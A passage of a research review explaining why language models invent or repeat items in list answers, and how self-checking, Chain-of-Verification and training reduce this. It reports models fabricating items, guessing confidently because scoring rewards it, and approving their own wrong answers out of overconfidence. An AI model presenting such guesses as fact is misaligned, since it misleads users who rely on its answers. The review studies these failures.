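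The evidence that models keep listing items after the correct answers run out comes mainly from Ivgi and colleagues, who tested the older Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They first asked for 25 answers, then removed the number, so that a prompt read "The following colors are in the Olympic rings". The Pythia models still added items beyond the true list. From the smaller models to the larger ones, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, but invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

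The researchers also replaced the subjects of some QAMPARI questions with invented names, such as Haru Tanemura, a manga artist who doesn't exist. The Pythia models never declined to answer. Invented titles accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and over 30% of those from larger models.

Ivgi and colleagues found that prompting models to stop hardly helped. They asked the instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all of them gave more false items than they had without this request. For the other models, they put three examples in the prompt, each a short list that ended and was followed by a new topic. Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven items per list on average, while Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often did move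 on to a new topic.

The main objection to these experiments is that many of the models had never learned to stop. A base model has learned only to continue text, and it generally can't write anything shorter than the texts it saw in training. Models with instruction training end their answers more often. Llama 3 70B stopped early and gave fewer correct, false and repeated items, but the share that were false hardly changed. GPT-4 declined to continue for about 7% of the questions in the study by Wen and colleagues. A model can therefore learn to stop, but stopping early doesn't by itself make its answers more accurate.

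The way people ask can also lead a model to keep listing items after the correct ones run out, as the two requests for more answers may have done with GPT-4. The prompt "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" is false, so no true list can complete it.

Models may also fail to distinguish questions with a limited set of answers from open-ended ones. *Are LLMs Aware that Some Questions are not Open-ended?* (Yang and Zhao, 2024) measured how strongly Llama 2 and Falcon models favoured particular next words, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single word has all the probability. The largest Llama 2 model averaged 0.949 on questions about world knowledge and 0.951 on creative writing, so it favoured particular words no more strongly on the factual questions. But this is weak evidence about list questions, because a model should spread its probability over many words when many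 answers are correct.

### Length and position

If the familiar items come first, accuracy should fall towards the end of a list. Ivgi and colleagues checked this by labelling each item in order. Pythia-12B almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Every combination of model and dataset they tested showed the same order, far more consistently than chance would produce (p < 10⁻⁸ in each case).

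Some of this order is unavoidable. A repeat can't come before the item it repeats, and none of the 95 questions had more than 15 correct answers, so a list of 25 must contain at least 10 items that are false or repeated. A model that gave every correct answer first would produce the same pattern even if list length had no effect on its accuracy. Still, the result shows that these models tended to give all the correct answers they could recall before they started inventing others.

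Choosing tokens at random can make errors appear sooner. When the researchers raised the temperature, Pythia-12B repeated itself less but gave more invented items and fewer correct ones. To explain the loss of correct items, they give the example of a correct answer whose first token has a probability of 0.51. A model that always takes the most probable token will choose it, but a model that picks tokens in proportion to their probability will skip it almost half the time.

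In ListQA's results, F1 was only 1 to 3 points lower on questions with longer reference answers, and it stayed roughly level from four answers to eight. These results seem at first to contradict a strong effect of length. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the number of items matters much less than having to give details about each one.

However, they compared questions with different numbers of correct answers rather than early and late items in the same list. A larger set of correct answers also makes each guess more likely to be right, which may offset the difficulty of recalling more of them.

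The two sets of results are compatible if accuracy falls because a model runs out of answers it knows, not because the list is long. That might happen at the third item for a minor film award and at the fortieth for Australian animals. This explanation would also fit GPT-4's list of lighthouses, which was bad from the start, and GPT-4o's biographies, which became only slightly less accurate as they got longer. A firmer test would label every item in many long lists and compare its position with how often it appears in the training data.

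### Training and scoring that reward guessing

None of this explains why a model doesn't indicate when it has run out of answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training produces errors even if the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use then reward guessing.

They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their first premise is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

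error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text. The second premise is that δ is small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down could improve the training objective, so training tends to remove the difference.

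The third premise is that some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned it can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

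Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". The fourth premise is that most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, may score a hedged answer lower than a fair answer with some false content. The final premise is that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models keep guessing.

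The pretraining part of the argument applies only loosely to lists. It works well for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. But if a question has 500 correct items and 1,000 plausible wrong ones, and a response is a single item, |V|/|E| is 0.5. A model could then misclassify a quarter of the test statements without the formula implying that it must give any wrong answers.

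If a response is a whole list, the term becomes tiny again. With the same 1,500 candidates, only about one in 59,000 random lists of ten would contain no wrong items. But a list with one false item then counts as the same error as a list with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and write that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Their formula can therefore set a minimum error rate per question, but not a useful one per answer.

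The argument about scoring applies better to questions with many correct answers. F1 gives partial credit, but it also rewards a model for adding any item whose chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1 score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training can reward a plausible made-up answer more than "I don't know."

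Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. They proposed the rule for single answers, but a grader could apply it to each item in a list. A model would then do best by listing the items above the threshold and stopping there.

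There are several objections to using the argument to explain why today's models err. The formula gives a useful minimum error rate only for a calibrated model, and later training can upset calibration, as it did for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues themselves point out that a model could avoid hallucinations by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, doing sums with a calculator and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Test scoring can't be the whole cause, because Pythia's base models invented list items without any of the later training. The survey of tests shows that guessing raises scores, but the paper has no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results.

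The evidence on later training is mixed. Ivgi and colleagues found that versions of their models with instruction training repeated themselves less and gave more false items than the base versions, which fits the argument. In ListQA, however, instruction training increased the share of answers with fewer than three items, the minimum in the instructions. That share rose from 3.6% to 29.0% for Gemma 4 31B, from 10.2% to 20.2% for Qwen 3.5 35B and from 6.3% to 11.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B. If training had only taught these models to guess, short lists should have become rarer. But the prompts also differed, because only the base models' prompts included five example lists, which may have led those models to write longer lists.

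### Breadth against validity

A model could avoid most false items by giving only the answers it is most confident in, but it would leave out many correct ones. Theorists have studied an abstract version of this choice. In their setting, a learner receives more and more true examples from an unknown set. Its only other information is that the set belongs to a possibly infinite collection of candidates. The learner has validity (which theorists call consistency) if it eventually produces only new members of the set. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every member it hasn't yet received.

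In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner can always achieve validity if the candidates can be numbered one by one. Their method gave up breadth, and they asked whether a learner could have both. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that a learner can't have both for most collections of candidates.

The proof shows that a learner with both properties could be used to identify the unknown set among the candidates, by checking which strings it could produce. But older results show that, for most interesting collections of candidates, no procedure can reliably do this from true examples alone, so no such learner can exist. The proof requires a way to check whether the learner could produce a given string, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any system that writes one token at a time. Letting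 the learner omit a finite number of members doesn't help, at least if its output eventually stops changing.

The theorem also requires the unknown set to be infinite, so it doesn't apply to a single factual list, such as the 88 constellations or the animals unique to Australia. A learner that always guesses exactly the items it has seen so far will eventually be right about any finite set. The set of everything a model could write is infinite, so the theorem may apply to the model as a whole, but it doesn't predict which questions will produce errors.

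The theorem also does not predict how many errors a model will make. A learner fails the validity test if it has any chance of producing something false. A model that named one false animal in a trillion would fail, yet its lists would be excellent for any practical purpose. The theorem also describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas the practical problem is that the training data contains too few examples of obscure items.

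Real models can improve in both breadth and validity. On ListQA, extended reasoning raised both precision and recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. But when a model's knowledge is fixed and the only choice is how far to continue the list, there is still a trade-off, because each further item is less likely to be right.

The theory has an exception that may be its most useful part for lists. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can have both breadth and validity if it also sees examples labelled as outside the set, and they suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide such examples. A list of Australian animals that omits the echidna doesn't show that the echidna is a wrong answer, because the list may be incomplete. A model can learn that an animal is a wrong answer more directly from an example that labels it as wrong.

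## Why a model's check of its own answers misses errors

A model can remove some of its own mistakes if it can judge answers better than it can produce them. Self-evaluation means asking a model whether its own answer is correct, and it needs no documents, search engine or second model. Wen and colleagues tried it on GPT-4's tail answers, the last quarter of each list. GPT-4 recognised most of the bad answers but approved about three in ten of them.

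### GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers

The researchers asked GPT-4 about one item at a time, with questions such as "Does kale belong to vegetables that are high in proteins?" In the prompt, they promised a $100 tip for a factually correct answer, told GPT-4 to think step by step and included several examples written by people. GPT-4 had to judge each item correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Copilot, which supplied the ground truth, got the same prompt plus an instruction to search online first.

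The table gives each combination of labels as a share of all tail answers.

| Ground truth | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 20.98% | 8.37% | 2.25% | 31.60% |
| Correct | 9.30% | 47.77% | 2.78% | 59.85% |
| Unverifiable | 3.30% | 3.73% | 1.52% | 8.55% |
| Total | 33.58% | 59.87% | 6.55% | 100% |

GPT-4 agreed with the ground truth on 70.27% of the answers, so 29.73% of its verdicts were wrong. The paper gives this error rate as 28.47% in one place and 28.77% in another. Leaving out a cell wouldn't produce either number, because even the smallest cell is larger than the discrepancy. The discrepancies are probably arithmetic or typing errors, and are too small to matter.

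A checker that called every answer correct would have agreed with the ground truth 59.85% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of the gap between generating and verifying facts, compares a checker with this kind of baseline, which always gives the more common verdict. GPT-4 beat the baseline by about ten points.

GPT-4 wrongly approved 12.10% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 12.08%. Because these mistakes almost cancelled out, its estimate of the overall error rate was very close. It approved 59.87% of the answers, and the ground truth labels 59.85% correct.

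GPT-4's "unverifiable" verdict was the least useful. Only 23% of the answers it called unverifiable had that label in the ground truth, while 42% were correct. GPT-4 also approved 44% of the answers that Copilot couldn't confirm or refute. Whether an answer is verifiable depends on what sources exist, and a model answering from memory can't look for them.

The 70% agreement may also overstate how often the verdicts were correct. Copilot ran on GPT-4, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes, which would appear in the table as correct verdicts.

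### Using the verdicts as a filter

Suppose GPT-4 deletes every tail answer that it doesn't call correct. The unqualified share of what remains is

(8.37 + 3.73) / 59.87 = 20.2%,

compared with 40.15% before. The filter lets through 30% of the unqualified answers (12.10 out of 40.15) and deletes 20% of the correct ones (12.08 out of 59.85). An average tail of 13 answers starts with 7.8 correct and 5.2 unqualified ones, and ends with 6.2 correct and 1.6 unqualified ones.

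Halving the error rate is useful, but a reader still has to check the resulting list. The tails that contained any unqualified answers had about six on average. If GPT-4 has a 70% chance of catching each one, and its verdicts are independent, it catches all six only 12% of the time.

The same filter would be harder to justify on a better list. If 10 out of 100 items were unqualified and GPT-4 judged them as accurately as it judged the tail, it would delete 7 of the bad items and 18 of the good ones. About 79% of its judgments would be right, compared with 90% if it approved everything. *The Future of Facts* likewise states that when one candidate in ten is wrong, a checker must be more than 90% accurate to be useful.

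Accuracy aside, the filter would still reduce the share of unqualified items in this list from 10% to 4%. A reader who intends to act on every item might gladly give up 18 good ones for that reduction, but someone looking for ideas would not.

### Testing GPT-4 on answers it had not given

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers from another model, LLaMA-2-13B, to 200 of the questions. They wanted answers that GPT-4 had missed, but a second model tends to name the same familiar items, so they changed how LLaMA chose its words.

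To choose the next token, LLaMA first represents the text so far as a column of d numbers, x. It then multiplies x by a matrix E, which has a row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result, y1 = Ex, contains a score for every token. The researchers replaced these scores with

y2 = y1 − λEE⁺Δy.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Mark the existing answers. Δy has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1/n if the token begins an answer that GPT-4 has already given, where n is the number of such tokens, and 0 otherwise.
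2. Estimate what those tokens have in common. E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, which works backwards from scores to a representation. Multiplying it by Δy gives the d numbers that would come closest to producing Δy if the model used them in place of x.
3. Lower the scores. Multiplying by E again turns this estimate back into scores, which are high for the marked tokens and for tokens with similar rows in E. The program subtracts these scores from y1 after multiplying them by λ, which sets the strength of the effect. The main experiment used λ = 80.

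Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "pea", "peas" and "okra", with the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x is (3, 2), their scores are 3, 3 and 2. GPT-4 has already listed "pea", so Δy is (1, 0, 0). The second step gives (0.5, 0), and the third turns this into (0.5, 0.5, 0). With λ = 4, the new scores are 1, 1 and 2, and the probability of "okra" rises from 16% to 58%. If the program had only subtracted 4 from the score for "pea", "peas" would have become the most likely token, and the model would have repeated the answer in the plural.

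In practice the pseudo-inverse made little difference. When LLaMA was only asked for more answers, 49.0% of the words in its lists duplicated GPT-4's. Lowering the scores of only the marked tokens reduced this to 34.4%, and the full method reduced it to 32.6%. The method is also crude because it uses only the first token of each answer. If GPT-4 has listed red cabbage, LLaMA becomes less likely to suggest any other food whose name starts with "red". Some repeats still remain. LLaMA's list of foods rich in vitamin A includes carrots and spinach, the first two items on GPT-4's list.

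The next table shows how GPT-4 judged the new answers.

| Ground truth | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.04% | 9.53% | 11.31% | 20.88% |
| Correct | 23.97% | 37.54% | 13.61% | 75.12% |
| Unverifiable | 3.18% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 4.01% |
| Total | 27.19% | 47.90% | 24.92% | 100% |

At face value, these results show that GPT-4 was very poor at checking answers. The ground truth labels 75.12% of the answers correct. GPT-4 accepted 50% of the correct answers and 46% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Its rejections were misleading, because 88% of the answers it called incorrect were correct, compared with 78% of those it called correct. It agreed with the ground truth on 37.6% of the answers, half as many as a checker that approved everything would have.

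### How far to trust the second table

The 0.04% figure is hard to believe. GPT-4 called 66% of its own incorrect answers incorrect, but only about one in 500 of LLaMA's. An ordinary weakness in checking would not explain this difference, particularly since GPT-4 readily called correct answers incorrect.

The likely explanation is that the table leaves out most of the errors GPT-4 caught. The paper describes the table as covering "ambiguous answers", and an answer from LLaMA counts as ambiguous only if it is correct and GPT-4 had missed it, or if GPT-4 misjudged it. This excludes wrong answers that GPT-4 rightly rejects and unverifiable answers that it calls unverifiable. The cells for these two outcomes contain 0.04% and 0.00%.

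Other figures in the paper allow an estimate of what is missing. About 48.1% of LLaMA's answers were ambiguous in this sense, and 32.6% overlapped with GPT-4's list. If the remaining 19.3% were wrong answers that GPT-4 rightly called incorrect, including them would mean that GPT-4 called 66% of LLaMA's incorrect answers incorrect, the same share as for its own. Of the answers it called incorrect, 36% would be correct, compared with 78% of those it called correct, so the reversal would disappear. The estimate is rough because the paper measures overlap in words rather than whole answers, but it doesn't need to be exact to show how much the selection matters.

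By the same estimate, only about 54% of LLaMA's new answers were correct, not 75%. The lower figure fits the lists printed in the paper better. For foods that are rich in vitamin A but low in fat, LLaMA suggested soybean oil and corn oil, which are almost pure fat. Well over half of the 20 capitals it listed as having more than two official languages are wrong under any interpretation, including Tokyo, Paris and Toronto. The lighthouses it listed include a "Woodenboat School Light", apparently named after a boatbuilding school in Maine.

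One result still holds, because every correct answer that GPT-4 had missed belongs in the table. GPT-4 approved only 50% of these answers, compared with 80% of the correct answers in its own tails, so it was much worse at recognising correct answers that it hadn't generated. The comparison is more reliable on LLaMA's side, because people also reviewed the labels for LLaMA's answers. A second model can fill gaps in a list, but GPT-4 as the judge would have rejected half of the useful additions.

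### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

GPT-4 listed raspberries among foods rich in vitamin A, but when Wen and colleagues asked about raspberries directly, it answered that they contain only small amounts of it. A list question requires the model to name foods with a given property, while the follow-up requires it to give the properties of a named food.

LLaMA gave Malabo, in Equatorial Guinea, as a capital with more than two official languages. The ground truth labels this answer correct, but GPT-4 marked it wrong. When asked how many official languages Malabo has, GPT-4 listed two, Spanish and Pidgin English, but the country's official languages are Spanish, French and Portuguese. The more direct question produced the false fact behind the wrong verdict, whereas in the raspberry case the right question exposes the mistake.

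Self-evaluation should therefore work best when a model has the relevant facts but hasn't applied them. In an example outside list questions, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a model did better on the exam when it reconsidered its answers, particularly on questions that combined several propositions. The paper attributes many of the original errors to inconsistency rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

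However, the raspberry example doesn't show that GPT-4 would have corrected its list. The researchers wrote the follow-up question by hand, after they knew which item was wrong, and the paper doesn't report what GPT-4 replied to the standard self-evaluation question about raspberries. A practical method has to write suitable questions for every item without knowing which ones are wrong.

### Chain-of-Verification

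*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that does this automatically in four steps. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and writes a final version based on the answers. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City, the model writes a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and leaves her out of the final list.

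The researchers tested the method with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, without a search engine. One test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", each with a reference list of about 600 names from Wikidata. The table compares the model's ordinary list with three versions of the method. In the joint version, the model plans and answers its checking questions in a single prompt that also contains its draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. In the factored version, it answers each one in a separate prompt.

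| Method | Precision | Correct items per question | Wrong items per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The two-step version more than doubled precision, but 64% of the remaining items were wrong. It did this by shortening the lists from 3.5 items per question to about one. The number of wrong items fell by 77% and the number of correct ones by 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct items relatively small, but it seems substantial.

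The losses were smaller in other tests. On a harder set of questions drawn from Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam, the factored version reduced wrong items from 4.05 to 1.52 per question, while correct items fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. On 418 shorter questions with several answers, it raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Recall can rise because the last step writes a new answer, which can include correct items that the draft lacked.

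The paper also reports that only about 17% of the items in the ordinary Wikidata lists were correct, but that the model correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those items. The 17% is the share of listed people who were born in the right city. The 70% is the share of questions about individual people that the model answered correctly. For most of these people the correct answer was a different city, so a correct answer often meant that the person didn't belong on the list.

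The model's accuracy on single facts helps explain the results in the table. If the model gets 70% of birthplaces right, a check should keep about 70% of the correct items and remove at least 70% of the wrong ones. In practice it should remove somewhat more, because even a false birthplace leads the check to remove a wrong item unless it happens to be the city in the question. The two-step version kept 64% of the correct items and removed 77% of the wrong ones, close to both predictions. A model's knowledge of single facts therefore limits how well it can correct a list.

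The form of the question also affects precision. In the factored version, on the Wikipedia categories, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, yes/no questions written by the model gave 0.19, and a fixed template asking whether the item answers the original question gave 0.16. An open question makes the model produce the fact instead of responding to a suggested answer. In an example from the paper, ChatGPT gave the right birth date for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida when asked for it, but then agreed with a wrong date when asked to confirm that one.

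GPT-4's self-evaluation used the template form, the weakest in this comparison. The instruction to think step by step may have offset some of that weakness, because a model that writes out what it knows about raspberries before giving a verdict is partly answering an open question.

### Why a model's own mistakes are hard to catch

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, measured how much step-by-step reasoning helps models detect false statements they wrote themselves. They had models make true sentences false by changing one detail, such as a musician's country, and then asked the same models whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23.3% of its false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.4% when it reasoned first. The share of true sentences it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 4% to 10%.

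These errors are somewhat artificial, because the models wrote them on request. Kadotani and colleagues tried to show that they resemble natural errors by hiding the false detail and having a model fill the gap. The model produced the same false detail in 3.17% of cases, compared with 0.775% by chance, so nearly all of the false details were ones it would not have produced unprompted.

GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to catch more errors in sentences about better-known facts. Across 20 groups of sentences, sorted by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages, the rank correlation between page views and the share of errors caught was 0.574. The model caught more than 80% of errors for some kinds of facts about geography and companies, but less than 40% for some about people and entertainment. So the check is weakest on obscure facts, which a model is also most likely to get wrong when it writes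 a long list.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied natural mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Withholding the answers it rejected would have lowered the error rate among the remaining answers only from 24.5% to about 18%.

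The table compares these checks. The Chain-of-Verification row shows the net change in the number of items, since that method rewrites the list.

| Check | Bad items that remain | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, its own tail answers | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 65B, two-step Chain-of-Verification | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, false sentences, immediate answer | 77% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, false sentences, reasoning first | 42% | 10% |
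| Gemma 3 27B, its own trivia answers | 68% | 2% |

The tests use different questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. But the checks that removed more bad items generally lost more good ones too. The one exception is Gemma, which removed more bad items and lost fewer good ones than GPT-4 Turbo did when answering immediately. Part of the difference between two checkers may be how readily they say "no", and the number of errors a checker caught means little without the number of correct answers it rejected.

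Gemma was much better at spotting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. On a shared set of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the same topic and 2% of answers to unrelated questions. A test that plants obvious errors in a list would therefore greatly overstate how well the model catches its own errors.

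Gemma can be expected to miss some of its own errors because its wrong answers are the ones that its knowledge made most likely. It always chose the token with the highest probability. If checking used only the same information in the same way, the model could never find a mistake. But once an answer is complete, the model can process it together with the question, which is a different computation from producing it. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which people may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

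Their measurements support this account. The model's internal state just after the answer, before any instruction to check it, predicted whether the model would later reject the answer. When the researchers corrupted the model's representation of the answer, it could no longer detect errors. Restoring the middle-layer state at the position just after the answer recovered much of this ability. So the model begins to assess its answer before anyone asks it to, though it still usually confirms wrong answers.

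Finding a mistake was also easier than fixing it. Gemma's second attempts raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it detected an error, it changed its answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right. This is less of a problem for lists, because the model can delete a doubtful item without replacing it.

### Confidence in its own answers

In the experiment with Gemma, the planted answers differed from Gemma's own, and the prompt also attributed them to somebody else. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the effect of attribution alone in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed models the same answer either as the models' own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident the models were that the answer was correct.

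The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The table shows the average increase in percentage points for three measures of confidence: the probability the model assigns to "true", a percentage it states, and a rating it chooses on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
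| Six open models, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, open-ended questions | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The researchers asked about each of the four options in a multiple-choice question separately. Only one option was correct, so the four confidence levels should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the model seemed to have given the answer, and between 135% and 243% when the user seemed to have given it. The model was therefore overconfident even when the answer was attributed to the user, and attributing it to the model increased the overconfidence.

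Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence level. This takes no extra effort and brings confidence closer to accuracy. It is less clear how much it helps separate correct items from incorrect ones, because the models were overconfident in both. Lowering the confidence in every item on a list by 15 points, for example, would not change their ranking.

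Two other papers suggest that attribution does matter when an answer is wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, finds that they favour their own answers over other models' answers more strongly when the answers are wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often leave an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from outside, which it calls a blind spot. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning.

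The models in *Self-Correction Bench* could often correct these errors when prompted, in some cases just by adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake. The paper suggests that models rarely correct themselves spontaneously because their training contained few examples of it. Most of its tests use mathematics, though, where a model can work through the steps again. That helps less when the model doesn't know a fact it needs.

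*Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing a model's work in a fresh session, where the text no longer looks like the model's own. Chain-of-Verification's two-step and factored versions also hide the draft from the model, and both were more precise than the joint version. But models can still miss errors with a fresh prompt. GPT-4 approved 30% of its own unqualified answers, even though the published wording of its self-evaluation question didn't say who had suggested the item.

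*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, as models go through more rounds of checking and correction, they get worse at recognising the correct responses still under review. Some decline is expected, since a correct response stays under review only if the model has already failed to recognise it as correct. Overall, the process still fixed more responses than it broke. For a list, it would make sense to stop checking an item once the model has approved it, but then any errors that pass the first check would remain.

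### Training models to check themselves

Researchers have also tried training models to check their own answers, instead of adding a check afterwards. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small and medium-sized open models on worked examples of this. In each example, the model answers a trivia question. A stronger model then writes a second question about the same fact, such as by rephrasing the original question or asking about something the fact implies. The model answers the second question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, the example ends with that answer. If they conflict, it ends with the model declining to answer.

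Many of these examples contain false answers, which ordinary training would teach the model to repeat. The training objective therefore excludes the false parts. They remain in the context, so the model learns to respond to them without being trained to reproduce them.

The table shows results on TriviaQA for three models, as percentages of all questions. The models declined the remaining questions. The comparison method trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

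| Model | Original: correct / wrong | Trained to decline: correct / wrong | Trained to verify: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

Verification training removed more than half of Gemma's wrong answers and reduced correct ones by 2.3 points. Training the model to decline removed more errors but reduced correct answers by 12.7 points. The tradeoff from verification training was much worse for Llama, which lost 4.1 points of correct answers while avoiding 5.1 points of wrong ones. That may be because the original Llama already declined more often and made fewer mistakes, so the most easily avoided errors were already gone.

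The benefit carried over to other question sets, but many errors remained. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were correct rose from 44.2% to 54.3%, so the model still got nearly half of the questions it chose to answer wrong. Most semi-open-ended questions also require combining facts.

The examples had to come from a similar model. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples produced by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5% of the questions, compared with 15.3% after training on its own examples. A developer therefore can't simply reuse another company's examples to teach a model where its own knowledge ends. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic AI models, reports using the same kind of training, with examples generated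 from an intermediate version of the model.

All these results are for questions with one answer, and the training would need changes to work on lists. If a model declines a whole question because one of its 52 answers fails a check, it also discards the other 51. It would have to decide about each item separately, which could require 52 verification questions. Two attempts at a long list can also differ without either being wrong, since one may name wombats and the other quolls.

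*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure better suited to lists. It scores every answer in a set of candidates twice, once by how likely the model is to produce it and once by how strongly the model endorses it when asked to check it. The two sets of scores should rise and fall together, but the paper finds a large gap between them on several tasks, including question answering. Its training method reduces the gap by 31.8% on average.

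A smaller gap would prevent cases like the raspberries, in which a model lists a food and then describes it as a poor source of the vitamin. But a model can also be consistently wrong. If it lists the echidna as unique to Australia and then confirms this when asked, it has no gap on that item, and self-evaluation would leave the mistake on the list.

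## Why uncertainty scores fail when several answers are right

An uncertainty score is meant to predict whether an answer is wrong without relying on the model's own judgment of it. Developers can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, add a warning or run a search. These scores work fairly well when a question has one correct answer, but when several answers are right, a model that has learned many of them can get the same score as a model that is guessing.

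### How the scores work

Token probability is the cheapest score to compute. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The uncertainty of an answer y to a question x is −ln p(y | x), which is zero if the model was certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Longer answers look less certain because their probability is a product of more factors, so many versions divide the result by the answer's length, T.

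To measure agreement, a program gives the model the same question several times and samples each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the most common answer appears in m of M samples, the confidence is m/M.

Semantic entropy combines the two ideas. The program groups samples that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and adds up the probabilities of the samples in each group. It then scales these totals so that they sum to 1. If P_k is the resulting share of group k,

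semantic entropy = −Σ P_k ln P_k.

This is zero when every sample means the same thing, and ln K when the samples fall into K equally likely groups.

Two more scores come from asking the model about its answer: its stated confidence, as a percentage, and the probability it gives to the word "True".

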